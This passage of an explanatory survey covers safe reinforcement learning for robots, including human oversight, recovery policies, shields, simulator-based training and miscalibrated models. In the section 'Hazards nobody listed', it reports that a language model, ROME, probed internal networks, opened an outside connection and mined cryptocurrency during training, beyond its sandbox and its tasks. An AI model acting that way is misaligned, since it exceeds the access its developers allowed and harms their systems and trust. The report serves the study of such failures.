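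The owner could slow the cart down instead. If the cart never exceeds 0.23 metres per second, the watcher can wait until it passes the mark 20 centimetres from the edge and still stop it in time. But a successful run then takes about 8 seconds rather than 1.9. The Atari experiments avoided this problem because the researchers chose only catastrophes that a player can avert at the last moment.

Some tasks on real robots are also too fast for a person watching to step in. Luo and colleagues trained a robot arm to whip a single block out of a Jenga tower. They considered it impractical to correct the arm during the movement, so they gave the learner 30 demonstrations instead.

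Other dangers develop slowly enough for a person to step in but are hard to see, like the excessive force in the countertop-wiping task. Cohen and Hutter add that a mentor may not recognise a dangerous sequence of actions when someone else carries it out, even if the mentor would never do the same. This is a reason to have the robot ask what the mentor would do instead of relying on the mentor to object.

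People also struggle to stay attentive once the learner improves. If a learner playing Pong attempts a catastrophic action once in 100,000 frames, and each frame takes 0.8 seconds, the person watching would wait about 22 hours between attempts. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023), in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*, consider the labour of supervision prohibitive for complex real-world tasks and warn that people can give wrong safety signals. They propose that the robot ask questions and explain its behaviour so that people can use their time better.

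### Replacing the watcher with rules

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, studied when operators step in during HIL-SERL training and wrote geometric rules to do the same job. Their system, AutoSERL, compares the position of the robot's hand with a single demonstration:

- **Drifting away.** If the hand is more than 2 centimetres from the current stretch of the demonstrated path, the system moves it back to within half a centimetre. It does this only if the nearest point lies ahead, so that the robot doesn't lose progress.
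- **Getting stuck.** If the hand makes less than half a centimetre of progress in 20 steps near the object, the system moves it to a safe point and replays the next part of the demonstration.
- **Letting go.** Once the robot completes the task with fewer than ten interventions in an episode, the system switches the rules off.

AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 trials of each of six tasks on real robot arms. A learner given 20 demonstrations but no corrections, and trained for the same time, succeeded in between 0 and 20 trials per task. The table compares how many minutes AutoSERL and HIL-SERL needed to reach 50 successes out of 50.

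| Task | AutoSERL | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB plug | 8 | 6 |
| Inserting a power plug | 8 | 8 |
| Hanging up a clothes hanger | 33 | 48 |
| Hanging up a correction tape | 25 | 60 |
| Hanging up a spoon | 35 | 70 |
| Opening a drawer | 45 | 45 |

The policy also improved on its teacher. For the power plug, it needed 54 steps where the demonstration had taken 99.

These rules remove the problems of fatigue and slow reactions, but their only information about hazards is what the demonstration implies. A 2-centimetre allowance is safe only if the demonstrator stayed further than that from every obstacle. Rules can also create danger. When the researchers kept the rule against drifting but removed the one for getting stuck, the robot did worse than with no rules, because the remaining rule sometimes steered it into positions close to failure. Keeping the rules on for too long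 also hurt performance, so the robot has to finish its training without their protection. The comparison with HIL-SERL used fixed start and target positions. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that one demonstration is not enough for tasks that can fail in many ways.

A later comparison on five tasks, four of them new to AutoSERL, supports that concern. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested both systems alongside their own, which learns when and how to help the robot. It can steer the arm back to a demonstration or run a programmed sequence of movements. It also periodically stops helping to check how much help the robot still needs.

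| Method | Average success | Human intervention rate |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

AutoSERL no longer matched HIL-SERL. It did worst at transferring a ring, where it succeeded 53% of the time against HIL-SERL's 83%, and it still had an intervention rate of 34% when folding a towel. UniIntervene++ succeeded more often than either and needed almost no human help. But Lin and colleagues kept human takeover as a safety backstop, so someone still has to be ready to stop the arm, though they will rarely need to.

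## Whether a robot must experience danger to learn to avoid it

A robot that learns from its own rewards or from an adjustable penalty has to make harmful mistakes before it learns to avoid them, while filters and certificates rely on knowledge of the hazards or on measurements from a safe distance. Researchers therefore disagree about whether a robot needs examples of failure at all and, if so, whether those failures have to happen to the real robot.

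### Learning from recorded failures

It is easy to tell that a robot has fallen or dropped something, but hard to list in advance every state and action that leads there. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, proposed that the robot learn this from examples, and accepted that "learning to be safe requires visiting unsafe states". Their learner trains a *safety critic*, a neural network that estimates the chance that an action will lead to a violation:

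F(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[F(s′, a′)]

Here c is 1 if s is a hazardous state and 0 otherwise, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is a discount factor separate from the one for rewards. Each episode ends at the first violation, so if γ is 1, F is the probability that a violation will ever occur. If γ is less than 1, a violation that is certain to happen in n steps counts as γⁿ.

The equation shows why the critic needs examples of failure. If c is 0 at every recorded step, setting F to 0 everywhere satisfies the equation, and the critic learns to predict that nothing is dangerous.

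The examples also have to come from fairly cautious behaviour. If the data include a learner's early random actions, a careful action may look dangerous only because a reckless one followed it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on a policy from which the critic has already removed the riskiest actions. They do this where failures are tolerable, such as in a simulator or on a slow-moving robot with a person present, and then use the critic to block risky actions in a new task. In tests on navigation, four-legged walking and handling objects with a five-fingered hand, the method had substantially fewer falls and drops than standard methods and learned faster.

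Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, collected failures deliberately before training began. For navigation tasks, they placed the robot at various points and steered it into the nearest obstacle. Their method has four steps:

1. Use the recorded failures to train a safety critic and a *recovery policy*, a learned fallback policy that picks the actions with the lowest estimated risk.
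2. At each step, let a separate *task policy*, which cares only about reward, propose an action.
3. Carry out the action if its estimated risk is within a threshold. Otherwise, let the recovery policy act.
4. Update the critic and both policies from the result.

When the recovery policy overrides the task policy, the task policy's data still record the action it proposed, so the task policy learns what its proposals lead to. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed its task. Relabelling also means that the recovery policy would have to stay on after training, as with the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues.

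The researchers scored each method by dividing its successes by its violations, after adding 1 to both. On six simulated tasks, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method. They also tested it on a da Vinci surgical robot, which had to bring its tool within 2 millimetres of a target without touching obstacles. There, Recovery RL scored 3 times as high as the next best method. The robot comparison included only two rival methods and three runs of each.

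Early evidence suggests that a robot can learn from a small number of failures. In one simulated task, an arm had to pull a block out of a group without toppling any. The researchers recorded 20,000 steps of this task, 363 of them with violations, but the method still did well with only 1,000 steps. If violations were equally common in the smaller set, it contained about 18. The method performed much worse without any recorded failures.

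Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked which policy was in control when violations still occurred. The ranges in the table cover two versions of the recovery policy.

| Task | Recorded steps | Steps with violations | Later violations under the recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 83–86% |
| Maze seen through a camera | 20,000 | 3,466 | 58–72% |
| Pulling out a block | 20,000 | 363 | 95–98% |
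| The same, with a moving obstacle | 20,000 | 896 | 27–55% |
| Surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 0% |

In the block task, the critic nearly always detected the danger, but the recovery policy could not prevent the violation or took over too late. With the surgical robot, all violations happened while the critic rated the task policy's actions as acceptable, even though about one in nine recorded steps had shown a violation.

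Detecting danger in time is especially hard when the point of no return comes well before the accident. The cart falls six steps after the start of its fatal eleventh push. With γ at 0.8, the critic's estimate for this push should be 0.8⁶, or about 0.26. Thananjeyan and colleagues used this γ with a threshold of 0.3 in one navigation task, and those settings would allow the fatal push because 0.26 is below the threshold. A higher γ gives earlier warnings, but they found that raising it too far makes safe and unsafe states hard to tell apart.

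*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets* (Thananjeyan, 2022), a later thesis, compared this approach with learning from past successes. A robot that learns from successes keeps a set of states from which it has already completed the task, and it may explore further as long as it can probably return to that set. This allows strong guarantees if the designer knows how the robot moves. A robot that learns from failures can work with a much larger safe set, because it doesn't have to treat every state without a past success as doubtful.

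### Learning without entering unsafe states

Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, make the stricter requirement that training never enter unsafe states. They collect data only with a *behaviour policy*, which they assume stays in the safe set. This policy can be poor at the task, but it must be random enough to try a variety of safe actions.

Plain Q-learning goes wrong with such data because untried actions keep their starting values. If the behaviour policy always brakes in the cart's critical state, the estimate for braking falls to −8 while the two fatal actions stay at 0, as in the earlier example. The update takes the maximum of the three, so it treats the critical state as worth 0 and passes that value back to earlier states.

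Lim and colleagues replaced the maximum with an average that gives little weight to actions the behaviour policy rarely takes:

target = r + γ · λ · ln[sum over actions a of b(a) · exp(Q(s′, a)/λ)]

where b(a) is the behaviour policy's probability of taking action a in the next state s′, adjusted slightly so that it is never exactly zero. The term after γ is the highest expected Q-value that any policy could achieve in s′ after a penalty of λ times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from b. The policy that achieves it picks each action with a probability proportional to b(a) · exp(Q(s′, a)/λ).

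For the cart, we assume adjusted probabilities of 0.998 for braking and 0.001 each for pushing and coasting. The table shows the effect of λ in the critical state.

| Rule | Value of the critical state | Chance that the final policy brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 0 | 0% |
| New target, λ = 1 | −6.1 | 14% |
| New target, λ = 5 | −8.0 | 99% |

The new target corrects the error only if λ is large enough compared with the rewards. But a larger λ also keeps the learner closer to the behaviour policy, which leaves less room for improvement.

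The first test was FrozenLake, a small grid in which the learner must reach a goal without falling into holes. The behaviour policy was designed never to take an action that leads to a hole. Both plain Q-learning and the new method learned to outperform this policy, and the new method learned faster and more consistently. However, FrozenLake is easy for plain Q-learning because the only reward is +1 at the goal. Falling into a hole earns zero, so the starting value of zero for untried actions happens to be correct.

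In CartPole, a harder task, the learner balances a pole on a moving cart and earns 1 point per step, up to 500. The researchers counted a tilt of more than 9 degrees as unsafe. They trained a network to imitate an ordinary feedback controller, with some randomness added, and used it as the behaviour policy. When the learner could only push left or right, the new method consistently reached the maximum score, while most rival methods failed or were unstable. The new method also learned steadily when the learner could choose any force within a range. Among policies that scored close to 500, those from the new method had the lowest share of episodes with an unsafe tilt in almost all settings.

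In the two settings that combined continuous forces with a behaviour policy fitted to recorded data, the method learned policies that were cautious but scored low. Lim and colleagues attribute this to errors in the fitted behaviour policy. They also warn that a fitted policy is not guaranteed to stay within the recorded states, because fitting can give some probability to actions that lead outside them. They therefore used fitted policies only to calculate the target and never to collect new data.

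These results show that a learner can improve without any failures in its own data, but someone still had to know where the danger was. In FrozenLake, the researchers knew which moves led to holes, and in CartPole they had a controller that could already balance the pole. Lim and colleagues describe the assumption that the behaviour policy stays in the safe set as "primarily conceptual", since it may be trivial to satisfy in some environments and difficult in others.

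### Letting the failures happen in a simulator

A simulator can supply many examples of danger without damaging the robot. But a policy that narrowly avoids a crash in simulation may cause one in reality if the floor is more slippery or the motors respond more slowly than simulated.

The usual remedy is *domain randomisation*, which trains the policy in many versions of the simulator with different physical properties, such as friction. *SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) explains why this can still underestimate the real cost. Suppose a car has a safety budget of 1 and trains on four simulated floors. It incurs no cost on three and a cost of 3 on the slipperiest. The average is 0.75, so the policy meets the budget in training. But if the real floor is like the slipperiest one, the cost is three times the budget. The real floor may also differ from all four.

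As and colleagues proved a limit on how much worse the real cost can be:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + [γL / (1 − γ)] · average model error

The model error is the distance between the next state the simulator predicts and the one that would really follow, averaged over the situations the policy encounters in simulation. L is the most the expected future cost can change per unit change in the state. With γ at 0.99, the error is multiplied by 99L. If L is 0.1 per centimetre, an average error of 1 centimetre per step could raise the cost by as much as 9.9.

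Nobody can measure the model error without data from the real robot, so SPiDR estimates it from disagreement between simulators. At each step, several versions of the simulator predict the next state from the same state and action. SPiDR adds up the variances of their predictions and charges the learner

cost + λ · variance

This has the same form as SOOPER's pessimistic forecast. The learner then avoids manoeuvres whose outcome depends strongly on details the simulator may have wrong. In the experiments, eight versions were enough to keep the robots within their limits and added little to the training time.

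According to the accompanying theorem, a policy that solves the penalised problem will also meet the budget on the real robot, provided that some policy can meet the stricter budget and the penalty is at least as large as the model-error term. If the mismatch is bounded, a large enough λ makes the penalty large enough, but the value needed depends on the unknown real robot, so in practice the designer has to choose it by judgement and testing. Disagreement between versions of the simulator can also miss an error that they all share. In one simulated race-car test, where the training simulator left out some of the relevant physics, SPiDR was still able to stay within the limit, and it was the only one of four methods to do so.

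As and colleagues then trained policies entirely in simulation and ran them on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. SPiDR met the safety limit on both, whereas policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met it in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on the real machines. The race car also did its task better with SPiDR, because the ordinary policies drove too fast and often overshot the target. On the Go1, SPiDR completed every trial without a fall, while RAMU, a rival method designed for uncertain physics, followed its commands in only about 12% of trials and fell in the rest.

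SPiDR finishes learning before the real robot moves, so it can't learn about anything the simulator left out. To address this, As and colleagues suggest combining policies trained this way with safe exploration on the real robot, as SOOPER does.

A robot can also use a simulator to learn only safety and leave the task for later. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, argue that staying safe usually works the same way everywhere, just as a hiker who can keep their balance can walk on unfamiliar paths with little risk. They first train a *safety policy* that brings the robot back to a comfortable state, such as one where a pole is nearly upright. They then hold this policy fixed and train a second one to reach different goals, with the safety policy ready to take over.

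The switching rule uses an estimate of how many steps the safety policy would need to bring the robot back. The safety policy earns 1 for each step in a comfortable state, so if it needs T steps to get there and then stays, its return is

x = γᵀ / (1 − γ), which gives T = log[(1 − γ)x] / log γ

If γ is 0.99, a return of 50 corresponds to about 69 steps. As a precaution, the rule averages over the worst 10% of predicted outcomes. In the pole task, the safety policy took over when this average exceeded 70 steps and handed back control when it fell below 30. In the version that worked best on this task, the safety policy also took over if the way back was predicted to pass too close to a failure.

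The method was tested on a pole on a cart and on a simulated Skydio X2 drone. Neither has an emergency stop, and even doing nothing leads to failure.

| Task | Runs | Steps per run | Most failures in one run | Success in reaching goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 12 | 500,000 | 27 | about 70%, against 98% for a standard learner |
| Drone | 9 | 1,000,000 | 7 | almost the same as a standard learner, but more variable |

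Some runs with a safety policy had no failures. The standard learner, which ignored safety, had far more failures on both tasks. Most of the variation came from the first phase of training. One of the four safety policies for the pole prevented every failure in all three of its runs, while the worst allowed more than 25 in a run. In the pole runs that the researchers analysed, every failure happened after the safety policy had taken over. Typically, the networks' risk estimates differed widely just before the failure, which suggests that the safety policy had too little training in such states.

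The counts leave out any failures during the first phase, which lasted at least 2 million steps. Both phases also took place in simulation, so the results don't show how well the safety policy would work on a real drone, and seven crashes would be too many for most owners of one.

### Why an agent that tries everything is destroyed

How much danger a robot must experience also depends on what it is supposed to achieve. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that one very ambitious goal leads almost inevitably to disaster. Their theorem has these assumptions:

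- **Any computable environment.** The agent has a performance guarantee in every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate to any desired accuracy. The environment may depend on the agent's whole history, and it never resets.
- **Eventual optimality.** In each of these environments, with probability 1, the agent's expected future reward gets ever closer to the best that is possible from its current position. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the expected future reward is a discounted average on the same scale.
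- **No Heaven.** In the environment the agent is actually in, no course of action has an expected future reward that approaches 1. In other words, near-maximal reward for ever is not available.

Under these assumptions, any given event E will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. E remains accessible if some recognisable situation occurs infinitely often, and each time a fixed, computable plan of k steps would cause E with probability greater than ε, where k and ε > 0 stay the same.

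If E is the agent's destruction, either the agent is destroyed or it eventually loses any real chance of destroying itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome *incapacitation*, because an advanced agent in the real world would normally have many ways to destroy itself, and losing them all would mean a huge loss of ability.

The proof first shows that the agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose the cart has driven off its table 1,000 times and survived. There is a computable world that is identical to the real one so far but gives maximal reward forever after the 1,001st time. The agent's guarantee covers that world too, so the agent can't stop at 1,000. The same argument applies after any number of attempts. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, a possibility he could never rule out because he never tested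 it.

Each attempt at a dangerous plan destroys the agent with probability at least ε, so the agent's chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 1,000, the chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is at most about 1 in 22,000, and it approaches zero as the attempts continue.

The conflict between safety and Q-learning's need to try every action infinitely often concerned one algorithm, but this theorem covers every exploration method that achieves the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues proved a similar result for agents that become optimal only on average over time. They also found that the three best-known agents with such guarantees try everything even if heaven exists.

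The theorem doesn't apply to Recovery RL, safe-support Q-learning or learning in a simulator, because none of them is guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment. Safe-support Q-learning is the clearest example, since its robot never tries actions outside the behaviour policy's range during training. If one of those actions led to unlimited reward, the robot would miss it. But training can't destroy the robot as long as the behaviour policy stays in the safe set.

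The theorem assumes that the robot can't be reset after a failure, so it doesn't apply in simulation, where the robot can try dangerous actions repeatedly. A SPiDR policy no longer explores once it is on the real robot, so it may never learn about an opportunity that was missing from the simulation. The goal-exploration method keeps exploring, but its safety policy blocks some actions, so it can't guarantee optimality either.

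Recovery RL also blocks some actions, but it allows any action whose risk, as estimated by its critic, is below the threshold. If this leaves a fixed chance of a violation at every step, however small, a violation becomes almost certain over a long enough time. When the theorem does not apply, destruction no longer follows from the performance guarantee, but its likelihood still depends on the critic's accuracy.

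Cohen and colleagues' solution sets a less ambitious goal and leaves exploration to a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, asks the mentor to act when it expects to learn a lot from the result, and otherwise takes the action that looks best. It has the same performance guarantee as Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, and also asks the mentor less and less often.

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in a 10-by-10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of being a trap that carried a large, permanent penalty. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee asked for help on about 7% of steps. On average over 20 runs, it earned more than both its mentor and three agents with the stronger guarantee, which explored until they fell into traps. Cohen and colleagues caution that Mentee is safe only when it explores. When it acts on its own beliefs, it can still destroy itself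 if it generalises badly from what the mentor has shown it.

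## What happens when the knowledge of danger is wrong

For a robot to avoid danger without first experiencing it, someone has to supply knowledge of the danger in advance, and that knowledge can be wrong. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) compares what several families of methods need before training starts. Some need a recovery policy, while others need a cost for each constraint, a small region known to be safe, or a model of the robot. The table compares the five views in the same way.

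| View | What it assumes | What happens if that is false |
|---|---|---|
| Stay close to the expert | The expert's actions are safe, and so are small variations on them | The learner copies the expert's damage, or experiments in a critical state that resembles a safe one |
| Keep harm within a budget | The cost function charges for every kind of harm, and any starting policy is within budget | The learner causes uncharged harm freely, or exceeds the budget from the first episode |
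| Filter actions | The model of the robot and the list of hazards are correct | The filter permits an action that ends in a violation |
| Certify from data | The starting region is safe, the smoothness constant is right, and the true values lie within the model's ranges | The robot enters a hazardous state deliberately, to gather data |
| Rely on a person | The person notices danger in time, or acts safely when asked | The damage happens before the person reacts, or the learner copies a bad answer |

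A learner with an adjustable penalty can correct some of these errors by itself. It doesn't rely on a preset braking distance. If the brakes are weak, it exceeds its budget, the penalty rises, and it learns to brake earlier. But this correction requires accidents, so it helps only if the robot survives them. A filter prevents accidents while its assumptions hold, but the first sign that an assumption is false may be a violation.

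### Brakes weaker than the filter assumes

Suppose the cart's filter uses a braking rate of 2 metres per second every second, but the brakes are worn and slow the cart by only 1.5. Pushing works as before, so after ten pushes the cart is moving at 2 metres per second with 1 metre of table left. But it needs 2² / (2 × 1.5) = 1.33 metres to stop instead of 1. A filter that checks only whether the cart can still stop permits the tenth push and then brakes at every step. The cart goes over the edge in the seventh step of braking, at 1 metre per second.

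The more cautious barrier filter, with ρ at 0.5, replaces the tenth push with coasting. The cart then has 1.01 metres left at 1.8 metres per second, but it needs 1.08 metres to stop, so it falls too. The fault first shows one step after braking starts, when the speed has dropped by 0.15 metres per second instead of 0.2, and by then the cart can no longer stop in time.

The owner can repair the filter by using the weakest braking that seems possible. If that is 1.5, the barrier function becomes

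h = d − v²/3

instead of d − v²/4. Even with ρ at zero, the filter now permits only nine pushes and then requires braking. The cart starts to brake 1.19 metres from the edge and stops 11 centimetres from it.

At speed v, this margin takes up v²/12 metres of the table. The data table shows the maximum distance from the left-hand end at which the cart may still be travelling at each speed.

| Speed | Filter assumes 2 m/s² | Filter assumes 1.5 m/s² | Table lost |
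|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 1.94 m | 1.92 m | 2 cm |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.75 m | 1.67 m | 8 cm |
| 1.8 m/s | 1.19 m | 0.92 m | 27 cm |
| 2.0 m/s | 1.00 m | 0.67 m | 33 cm |

The cart needs a metre to reach 2 metres per second, so the stricter filter never lets it go that fast. If the brakes are sound, the owner has given up this speed unnecessarily. The margin also protects only against errors up to the chosen worst case. If the brakes can slow the cart by only 1.2 metres per second squared, the cart needs 1.35 metres to stop after nine pushes but has only 1.19 metres left.

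The owner could measure the brakes instead. A test stop from 1 metre per second, near the left-hand end, takes 25 centimetres with sound brakes and 33 with worn ones. Several recent methods similarly learn a model from data and keep a margin for whatever the data leave uncertain.

### Shields for uncertain probabilities

Most shields that allow some risk require the designer to know the exact probability of every outcome. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built one that needs only a range for each probability. It takes four steps:

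1. Try every action in every state many times and count where each one leads.
2. Turn each count into a range that contains the true probability with a chosen confidence.
3. For every state, calculate the lowest risk of a violation the robot can achieve if the probabilities take their worst values within these ranges.
4. Give the robot a risk budget for the whole run, and allow only choices whose worst-case expected risk fits what is left of it.

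The third step solves the equation

risk(s) = min over actions a of [max over allowed probabilities of E(risk(s′))]

where s′ is the next state and the risk of a hazardous state is 1.

The ranges matter most for rare accidents. Suppose a robot crosses a patch of floor 100 times without falling. The simplest estimate of its risk is zero. The method's formula for the upper end of the range, when no try has ended in a fall, is

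1 − (τ/2)^(1/n)

for n tries and an allowed error of τ. With τ at 0.05, this gives 3.6% after 100 tries and 0.37% after 1,000. All the ranges have to be right at once, so a model with 1,000 possible transitions needs a τ of 0.05/1,000 for each to reach 95% confidence overall. The upper end after 100 safe crossings is then about 10%.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that every policy their shield allows meets the risk limit on the real system, as long as the true probabilities lie within the ranges. Under further conditions, the best policy the shield allows approaches the best safe policy as more data narrow the ranges.

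Counting can never prove that an outcome is impossible. The usual remedy is to assume that every possible outcome has at least a minimum probability. If the minimum is 1% and τ is 0.05, about 370 identical results are enough to rule out any other outcome. But if a fall really has a probability of 1 in 1,000, 370 tries have a 69% chance of including no falls, and the shield will then treat a fall as impossible.

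The researchers tested the shield in six small simulations, including grids with bombs and versions of Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action. A shield built from simple estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the safety limit when it had few or a moderate number of samples. The robust shield met the limit but earned less with few samples, and in a slippery version of Pacman the ranges were at first so wide that no shield could meet the limit. With enough samples, the robust shield did almost as well as one that knew the true probabilities.

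The samples came from a simulator that could start in any state and try any action, including the hazardous ones. A physical robot can't collect such data safely. But like earlier shields, this one can leave out whatever doesn't affect safety. In Pacman, it leaves out the coins, which have up to 2²⁸ possible arrangements, and uses 4,624 states.

### A learned model and a way back

A robot with continuous positions and speeds almost never returns to exactly the same state, so counting doesn't suit it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a Gaussian process to learn how the robot moves. The designer still has to supply a fallback policy and a safe set of states where that policy can keep the robot indefinitely.

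When the learner proposes an action, the model predicts a region that should contain the next state, then another region for each step the robot might take afterward under the fallback policy. Random disturbances and lack of data widen these regions. The robot may take the proposed action if every region avoids hazardous states and the last one lies entirely inside the safe set. Otherwise the fallback policy acts.

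The designer chooses a tolerated risk for each step, and the total risk over a run is at most the sum of the risks for each step. For example, a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step adds up to at most 10% over 1,000 steps. The proof requires smooth motion, prediction errors that are close to a normal distribution, and a model whose uncertainty estimates are large enough to cover its real errors.

The method had no violations at the end of training on any of ten simulated tasks, which included balancing a pole and steering around obstacles. CPO, which starts without a fallback policy or a safe set, still had violations on eight of them. But Goodall reports temporary violations early in training, while the model's uncertainty was still badly calibrated. The robot's first data also come from random actions, so the guarantee does not cover the period when the robot has the least data.

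A safe set can also be correct but too small to be useful. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables, the fallback policy took over at every step. The robot earned the full reward for staying upright and nothing for moving forward. Goodall attributes this to the difficulty of finding a good fallback policy and a large enough safe set for such a machine.

### Rules about sequences of events

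Some safety rules depend on what happened earlier. In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers and has to surface for oxygen. A rule might require it to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, or to surface only when it has one on board. The submarine's current position doesn't show whether it is about to break the first rule.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) extends recovery-based shielding to rules like these. An automaton tracks how far the sequence has progressed, for example how many steps have passed since the submarine picked up a diver. The learner's state includes the automaton's stage, so breaking the rule amounts to entering an ordinary hazardous state. As in Recovery RL, the learner trains its own fallback policy alongside a separate task policy, so the designer doesn't have to supply one.

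RECREG has three modes, for different amounts of prior knowledge.

| Mode | Source of the risk estimates | When the safety guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Known probabilities | From the start of training |
| Model-based | Probabilities estimated from counts | After enough visits to every state and action |
| Model-free | A learned safety critic | Once learning has converged |

All three assume that a dangerous action reveals itself within some fixed number of steps, H. Without constants and logarithms, the number of visits needed in the model-based mode is

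(H/ε)² · S

where S is the number of states and ε is the acceptable error in the estimated risk. A grid of 225 squares, with an H of 10 and an ε of 0.01, needs 225 million visits to every pair of state and action. Some of those pairs lead straight to a violation. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the shield may misjudge actions at first but eventually stops making mistakes. For a robot that cannot survive the early mistakes, this is little comfort.

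In small simulations, RECREG met the safety requirement in almost all cases over the last 100 episodes of training. The exceptions were mostly in larger environments. When both methods were given the exact probabilities, RECREG also earned more reward than ProbShield, an earlier shield, on all four tasks they shared. ProbShield divides the remaining risk among the possible next states, which gives the learner a much more complicated choice to optimise.

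On Seaquest, RECREG scored higher than the methods it was compared with and rarely broke either rule. An ordinary learner also seldom broke the rule about surfacing with a diver, because good play already follows it closely. The guarantees hold for this version only if the learned model of the game is accurate enough.

### Models that are confident and wrong

Small tolerated risks are especially sensitive to badly calibrated uncertainty. In most of Goodall's tests, the tolerated risk was 1 in 100,000 per step, a margin of about 4.3 standard deviations. If the true errors are twice as large as the model predicts, the actual margin is 2.1 standard deviations and the risk is about 1.6%, more than 1,600 times the tolerated level.

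Many methods, including SOOPER in its experiments, treat disagreement between several neural networks as a warning. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works for *latent world models*, which compress camera images into a short internal description of the state and predict how it will change. As with SOOPER's model, a learner can practise in runs simulated by the model. RECREG uses the same family of models for Seaquest.

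The researchers trained such models on four simulated control tasks, five times each. They started imagined runs of 50 steps from familiar and unfamiliar states, then carried out the same actions in the simulator to see where the robot's body would really have gone. Five additional networks predicted each next step, and the researchers measured how much their predictions differed.

When imagined runs started from unfamiliar states, the disagreement between the five networks was high at first but quickly fell to the level for familiar states, even as the gap between the imagined and real positions kept growing. The imagined runs seemed to drift towards situations that were common in the model's training data, where the networks agreed. A model that worked directly with joint positions and speeds became unstable in unfamiliar states, but its uncertainty stayed high, which at least gives a warning.

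A learned model of the cart might make the same mistake. Given a fast cart near the edge, it could predict that a few steps later the cart will be moving slowly in the middle of the table. Every network would then confidently predict a safe stop.

This could make a pessimistic forecast such as SOOPER's underestimate the risk. In the earlier example, the penalty for uncertainty put the car over its budget, so the fallback policy took over. If the imagined run drifted to familiar states, the penalty would shrink and the car might go ahead, although its real risk hadn't changed.

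The models also consistently predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator. Berger and colleagues suggest that the familiar situations tend to be ones where the robot is doing well. Their evidence for the drift is partly visual, and they call for a formal account of it. They suspect that better uncertainty estimates alone won't be enough, and that how these models represent the world may have to change. The predictions remained accurate when the model received a new image at every step, but a safety check needs predictions several steps ahead, before those images exist.

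Reusing data can create false confidence even when each test is statistically sound. Hashimoto and colleagues derived a test for identifying, with a chosen confidence, the states in a given region from which the robot can remain safe. That confidence applies to a region chosen in advance, but in practice a learner searches for a region that passes and repeats the search as it collects more data. If 100 unsafe regions each had an independent 5% chance of passing by mistake, the chance that at least one would pass is over 99%. The researchers therefore describe their repeatedly updated shield as a practical template, which needs a separate proof before the guarantee applies to it.

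### Hazards nobody listed

A perfect model of the robot doesn't protect against hazards missing from the designer's list. The filter can calculate the cart's stopping distance to the millimetre and still let the cart run over a cable, because the designer defined only the table edge as hazardous.

*Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on a language model called ROME, describes a case of this kind outside robotics. ROME learned by reinforcement to complete tasks by running code, and its developers intended its actions to stay inside a sandbox. In some training episodes, it probed internal networks, opened a connection to an outside machine and used processors to mine cryptocurrency. These actions were neither requested nor needed for the tasks. The developers first noticed them through alerts from a cloud firewall, not from the training curves, which had shown no sign of a problem. They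 suspected a misconfiguration or an intruder until they matched the times of the alerts to commands in the model's logs. They then sorted the incidents into categories and built training examples of safe ways to complete similar tasks.

The five views differ in how well they protect against unlisted hazards. A filter permits whatever its designer did not forbid, and a budget ignores any harm it does not count. A rover that certifies the ground by its slope will drive onto soft sand if the sand is flat enough. Staying close to an expert works better. A driver who always goes around the sand leaves no recordings of driving on it, so a learner that keeps to the recordings avoids it too, even if nobody explained why. A person watching may also recognise the danger if it is visible.

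Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent goes further by avoiding or asking about anything unprecedented. But neither this agent nor a learner that keeps to the recordings can tell soft sand from firm ground that nobody has driven on, so without help both would avoid the firm ground too.

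## What safety costs in learning and performance

A robot that avoids harmless ground may learn more slowly, because it takes roundabout routes or needs more data before each step. It may also end up with a worse policy, because the best behaviour lay outside the region it could enter. Both effects depend heavily on how many harmless actions the safety rules forbid along with the harmful ones.

### One wrongly forbidden cell

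Suppose a robot moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right, on this floor:

| Start | Mat | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Stairwell | Floor |
| Floor | Floor | Floor |

The shortest route crosses the mat and takes two moves. If the robot's filter misclassifies the dark mat as a hole, the only route left goes around the stairwell and takes six moves.

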